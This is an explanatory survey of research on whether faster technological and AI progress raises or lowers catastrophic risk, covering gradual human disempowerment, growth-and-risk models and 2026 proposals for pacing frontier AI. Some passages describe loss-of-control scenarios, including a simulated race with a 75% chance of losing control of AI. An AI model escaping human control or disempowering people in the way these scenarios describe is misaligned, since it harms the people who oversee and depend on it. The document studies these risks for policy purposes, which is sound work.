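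*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence even if no machine seeks influence. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because economies and governments need people's work. A government that gets its taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. It would have much less reason to do so if it got its money by taxing AI companies instead.

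Competition could spread the change from one institution to the next, because a firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose to one that doesn't. The winners can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to protect human jobs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, caused by many agents, and not defined by any single event.

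Prosperity could hide people's loss of economic power. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy. Suppose consumer spending grows by 3% a year while total output grows by 20%, because AI companies mostly buy from each other. After 20 years people would consume 80% more than at the start, but their share of spending would have fallen to about 3%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It would become absolute if AI companies outbid people for land, energy and other necessities.

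The most serious objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People often strike, elect new governments and form movements in response to what they expect, before it happens.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people wouldn't coordinate because pressure in one part of society weakens resistance in the others. But they can't assume that resistance will fail, because its chances depend on timing. A strike, for example, works only while employers need workers. Jedlička's alternative isn't especially reassuring either, since he thinks the expectation alone of advanced AI could set off major social conflict.

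Under Sienicki and Sienicki's test, people who hand decisions to AI aren't permanently disempowered if they keep the right to decide, have something to replace the AI with, and have institutions that can change the arrangement. A hospital that uses AI for every diagnosis could go back to using doctors if it still trained them, but it couldn't do so quickly if it hadn't trained any in 30 years.

### Why broad progress could be safer

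A broad acceleration has advantages over a single runaway system. Failures would probably start small, and people could learn from them. Chan and colleagues think AI could surpass people in mathematics and cybersecurity long before it does in everything else, which would give society time to prepare. Competing companies can test each other's systems and expose each other's mistakes. Chan and colleagues add that the spread of technology could preserve checks on power, and that progress in fields that favour defenders could make the world more stable.

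Faster growth would also pay for better protection. A country ten times as rich could afford spare vaccine factories and clean air in every public building. AI could speed up safety research and might help people reach agreement. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI helped groups with different political views find common ground. If a single company advanced rapidly in secret, the rest of the world would have little chance to use these advantages.

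The warnings and the money help only if people use them. PHP's developers had two years' notice of the underlying problem, and the businesses that depended on their work could easily have paid for a larger team. Rivals don't always make each other more careful, because close supervision takes time and a competitor may skip it. The advantages of broad progress are greatest for harms that start small and that people can reverse, and smallest for an engineered pandemic, which could do most of its damage the first time.

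## Whether faster progress raises or lowers total risk

Faster progress could make people safer by ending a dangerous period sooner, or put them in more danger by making them careless with each new invention. Which effect is larger depends on where the danger comes from.

### Risk per year and risk per invention

Some dangers last as long as a situation does. For example, each year that countries keep nuclear missiles ready to launch carries some chance of nuclear war. Other dangers come from taking a particular step, such as switching on a new kind of AI. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces this distinction between "state risk" and "step risk" to Nick Bostrom.

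Suppose people face a 1% chance of disaster every year until some technology ends the danger. If that takes 50 years, the total chance of disaster is 39%. If faster progress ends the danger in 25 years, the chance falls to 22%. Suppose instead that the danger comes from 20 inventions, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The total chance is 18% if speed doesn't change the risk of each invention, but 33% if haste doubles it.

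A real society faces both kinds of danger. The table combines the two examples and assumes that each invention's risk rises in proportion to the speed of progress.

| Speed of progress | Chance of disaster from the yearly danger | From the inventions | From either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 63% | 10% | 67% |
| Normal | 39% | 18% | 51% |
| Double | 22% | 33% | 48% |
| Four times | 12% | 56% | 61% |
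| Ten times | 5% | 88% | 88% |

Doubling the speed of progress makes disaster slightly less likely here, while a tenfold speed-up makes it much more likely. But if haste didn't make the inventions any riskier, a tenfold speed-up would reduce the total risk to 22%. The effect of speed on total risk therefore depends mostly on how well people can maintain their safety standards when progress is fast.

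### When growth buys safety

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) presents a model in which growth can make people safer. The simplest version of the model has only state risk, which depends on the level of technology. Faster progress can't raise the total risk in this version, because people spend less time at each level. If technology stopped advancing, disaster would eventually be certain, since even a small yearly risk adds up if it never ends.

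This version gives no reason to expect later technology to be safer. The main model therefore adds a government that can give up some consumption for safety, for example by banning a risky process or paying for systems that detect pandemics. With the values in their simulation:

yearly danger = c · A · x²

A is the level of technology, x is the fraction of possible consumption that people keep, and c is a constant. If technology doubles and people consume all they can, the danger doubles. If they hold consumption at its old level instead, x falls to 1/2 and the danger halves.

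A richer society will buy more safety if extra consumption loses its value quickly enough. Economists measure how quickly this happens with a number called gamma (γ). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's wellbeing. If γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before and wellbeing approaches a ceiling, so staying alive becomes more important than consuming more. In the model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1.

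The simulation uses a γ of 1.5, growth of 2% a year and a current risk of 0.1% a year. The risk peaks in about 25 years and then falls. Humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving, and jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

Step risk, the risk that comes with each new invention, weakens the case for speed. If the government does nothing, faster progress raises total risk whenever it makes each invention riskier, as in the table. Once a society is giving up consumption for safety, however, faster progress can lower total risk in the model. With the simulation's values, briefly doubling the speed of progress would reduce the risk of each step by about a third, even if the same speedup would have doubled that risk without a stronger safety policy.

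That result depends on safety measures that cover all ongoing experiments at once. Testing sewage for new viruses does this, but protective equipment doesn't, because each laboratory needs its own. The simulated society also makes no sacrifices for safety until the danger peaks, so faster progress of this kind would increase risk for the next 25 years.

A later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may be high. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds that this rate can have an upper limit if rushing makes experiments riskier. The table shows such a case, where risk is lowest somewhere between normal and double speed.

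### What would reverse the result

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which faster growth removes any chance of survival. In it, safety improves each year, however fast technology advances. If technology grows slowly enough, the yearly danger shrinks fast enough for the total over all years to stay finite. If it grows too quickly, the total grows without limit. This is a serious problem for AI-driven progress, because AI could speed up research much more than lawmaking.

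Governments may also fail to pay for safety even when they can afford it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that current policy on existential risk is far from optimal even by conventional economic standards. Rivalry could keep policy that way because, as a comment in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* points out, countries may spend money on dangerous weapons for fear of being conquered, however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that the response could come too late if an AI's values become fixed before people notice the danger.

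The time horizon matters too. Another participant in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* noticed that in an early version of the model, faster growth seemed to raise the risk over the first hundred years. If advanced AI arrives within decades, humanity may never reach the safer centuries that follow in the model.

### How much risk growth is worth

Even if growth raises the risk, its benefits might justify some danger. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) calculates how much, assuming that people would be perfectly safe without AI.

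In Jones's first example, AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. It makes sense to keep using the AI until that ratio reaches ten, when a 1% chance of extinction cancels out the benefit of 10% more consumption. If γ is 1, this happens after 40 years, when people consume 55 times as much and have taken a 33% risk of extinction. If γ is 2, people should stop after four and a half years, with 57% more consumption and a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, they shouldn't start in either case.

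Jones then considers a single gamble, with γ at 2. People should accept a risk of up to 4.9% in return for 10% annual growth, and only 7.1% even for infinite consumption. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk for 10% growth rises to 29%, because longer lives make up for the risk of death more directly than extra consumption does.

The same assumption about γ leads people to refuse most of the gambles in Jones's model and to pay for safety in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's. The models differ mainly in what happens if growth stops. Jones's calculation also leaves out the options of funding AI safety research or waiting until AI is safer.

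### Faster science and engineered viruses

In a similar calculation for ordinary science and biological weapons, *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) estimates the effects of pausing all science for a year. Small groups would gain the ability to engineer deadly viruses a year later than otherwise, but future generations would have about 0.25% less income and die a little over two months earlier.

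In Clancy's preferred model, science is worth continuing if the new dangers kill less than about 0.13% of people a year on average. He took his estimates of the danger from a forecasting tournament, in which the superforecasters' answers imply about 0.002% a year and the specialists' about 0.04%. Even on the specialists' figure, a dollar spent on science does as much good as giving $48 to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

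The risk of extinction can reverse this result. The specialists' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk of about one in 4,400, compared with one in 625,000 for the superforecasters. Using the specialists' figure, a pause is better if humanity's long-run future is worth more than roughly 100 to 500 years of the world's present wellbeing, but the threshold rises to at least 19,000 years using the superforecasters' figure.

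Clancy trusts the superforecasters more, partly because people who feared one kind of catastrophe also tended to fear unrelated ones, such as asteroid strikes, which suggests general pessimism. But superforecasters have since underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did, and AI could make it much easier to engineer a virus. This weakens the case for relying on the superforecasters' estimates, although it doesn't show that the biology specialists were right.

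Clancy puts the chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk at about 6%. He gets this figure by multiplying the chances that the specialists are right (25%), that a pause could still delay the danger (50%), and that faster science wouldn't help end it (50%). He accepts that the losses in those 6% of cases could outweigh the gains in all the others. His figures also describe one extra year of ordinary science, so they don't show what a century of progress in a decade would do.

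### Would slower growth help AI safety?

*Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (Yudkowsky, 2013) argued that slower economic growth would leave more time to make AI safe ("FAI" means "friendly AI"). According to *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, Yudkowsky reasoned that each insight in safety research depends more on earlier ones, so adding people speeds it up less than it speeds up AI research in general. He also reasoned that cheap computing power helps builders of unsafe AI more than builders of safe AI.

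Suppose building powerful AI takes 1,000 researcher-years of work that people can divide among themselves, while making it safe takes 20 insights, each of which takes a year and builds on the one before. With 40 researchers building AI, it arrives after 25 years, five years after the safety work is finished. If a richer world pays for 80 researchers, AI arrives after 12 and a half years, when only 12 of the 20 insights have been reached.

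Paul Christiano replied that wars and accidents don't speed up as much as the economy does, so fewer of them would happen before powerful AI arrived. People would also get more education before then, because they wouldn't age any faster. Yudkowsky answered that people would still have less time to think before each decision about AI.

AI systems doing research could produce a sequence of insights much faster than people, which changes the argument about whether faster progress raises or lowers total risk. But some safety work would still have to wait for experiments on more capable models, which might not exist until shortly before companies want to use them.

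### Changing the order of inventions

The order in which inventions arrive can matter more than their speed. Suppose a dangerous tool arrives in year 10 and a defence against it in year 15, with a 2% yearly chance of disaster in between. The total risk is about 10%. If both arrive in half the time, the risk falls to about 5%. Bringing only the defence forward by five years removes the risk, while bringing only the tool forward by five years raises it to about 18%.

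Bostrom uses the term "differential technology development" for deliberately speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones to change the order in which they arrive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering viruses may reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

John von Neumann argued in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques are so closely connected that any separation between them would break down within a decade. Clancy replies that even a few years of separation could be valuable if AI is about to transform the world.

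Defensive acceleration depends less on stopping anyone. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed it in 2023, and its supporters want to speed up work on defences such as secure software and protection against pandemics. Chan and colleagues suggest ways for governments to pay for beneficial work that the market neglects, including prizes, tax breaks, access to computing power and promises to buy a product once it exists.

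Researchers can change direction quickly in an emergency. A study that Clancy cites found that about 5% of scientific papers published after May 2020 concerned Covid-19. But inventing something sooner helps only if people use it. For example, millions of servers were still exposed to the PHP flaw after a fix was available.

AI could also help institutions respond faster. Chan and colleagues recommend bringing AI safely into government policy work and preparing emergency plans before AI progress speeds up. They also want AI tools that help branches of government check one another and help citizens detect and challenge abuses. These tools would help if technology advanced faster but safety policy didn't. They could speed up the analysis behind a new law, but politicians would still have to agree on it.

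### Pacing frontier AI

The 2026 pacing proposals would slow the most advanced AI instead. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. In November Dario Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

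David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to benefit themselves. Chan and colleagues support tools for pacing but warn that a government could misuse them to slow every company except a favoured one.

The AI Futures Project suggests several other rules, which Gan (2026) describes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. One would limit each leading company to a 1% existential risk per month. A company at that limit for a year would still create an 11% risk, and five such companies would together create a 45% risk if their risks were independent.

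Slowing down helps only if safety research reduces the danger during the delay. Gan points out that if a company makes the same advances over more months, the risk from each advance stays the same, while its existing models have longer to do harm.

Gan's simulation starts from the AI Futures Project's example of an 18-month race to AI that surpasses top experts, with a 75% chance of losing control along the way. The company can delay each advance by at most a year, because a rival might overtake it if it waited longer. It first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path. Its computing power quadruples in a year, so after a year's delay, research that would have taken half of its computing power takes only an eighth.

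The policy reduces the risk to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. These figures assume the lowest productivity of safety research at which the policy stays within its limits on risk and delay. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If it is much less productive than this, no rule can stay within both limits.

Pacing suits AI research because a few companies do most of the leading work and need huge amounts of computing power, which inspectors can detect. It would also delay the use of stronger models in other fields. But even if every leading company stopped training tomorrow, thousands of firms and laboratories would keep finding new uses for existing models, and nobody could recall the open-weight ones.

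Defensive technology and faster institutions can reach those firms and laboratories, but they take longer to work. A 60- to 90-day wait might be long enough to test a new model but is far too short to build a vaccine factory. Governments would have to start work on these defences well before a pause, whichever company is ahead.
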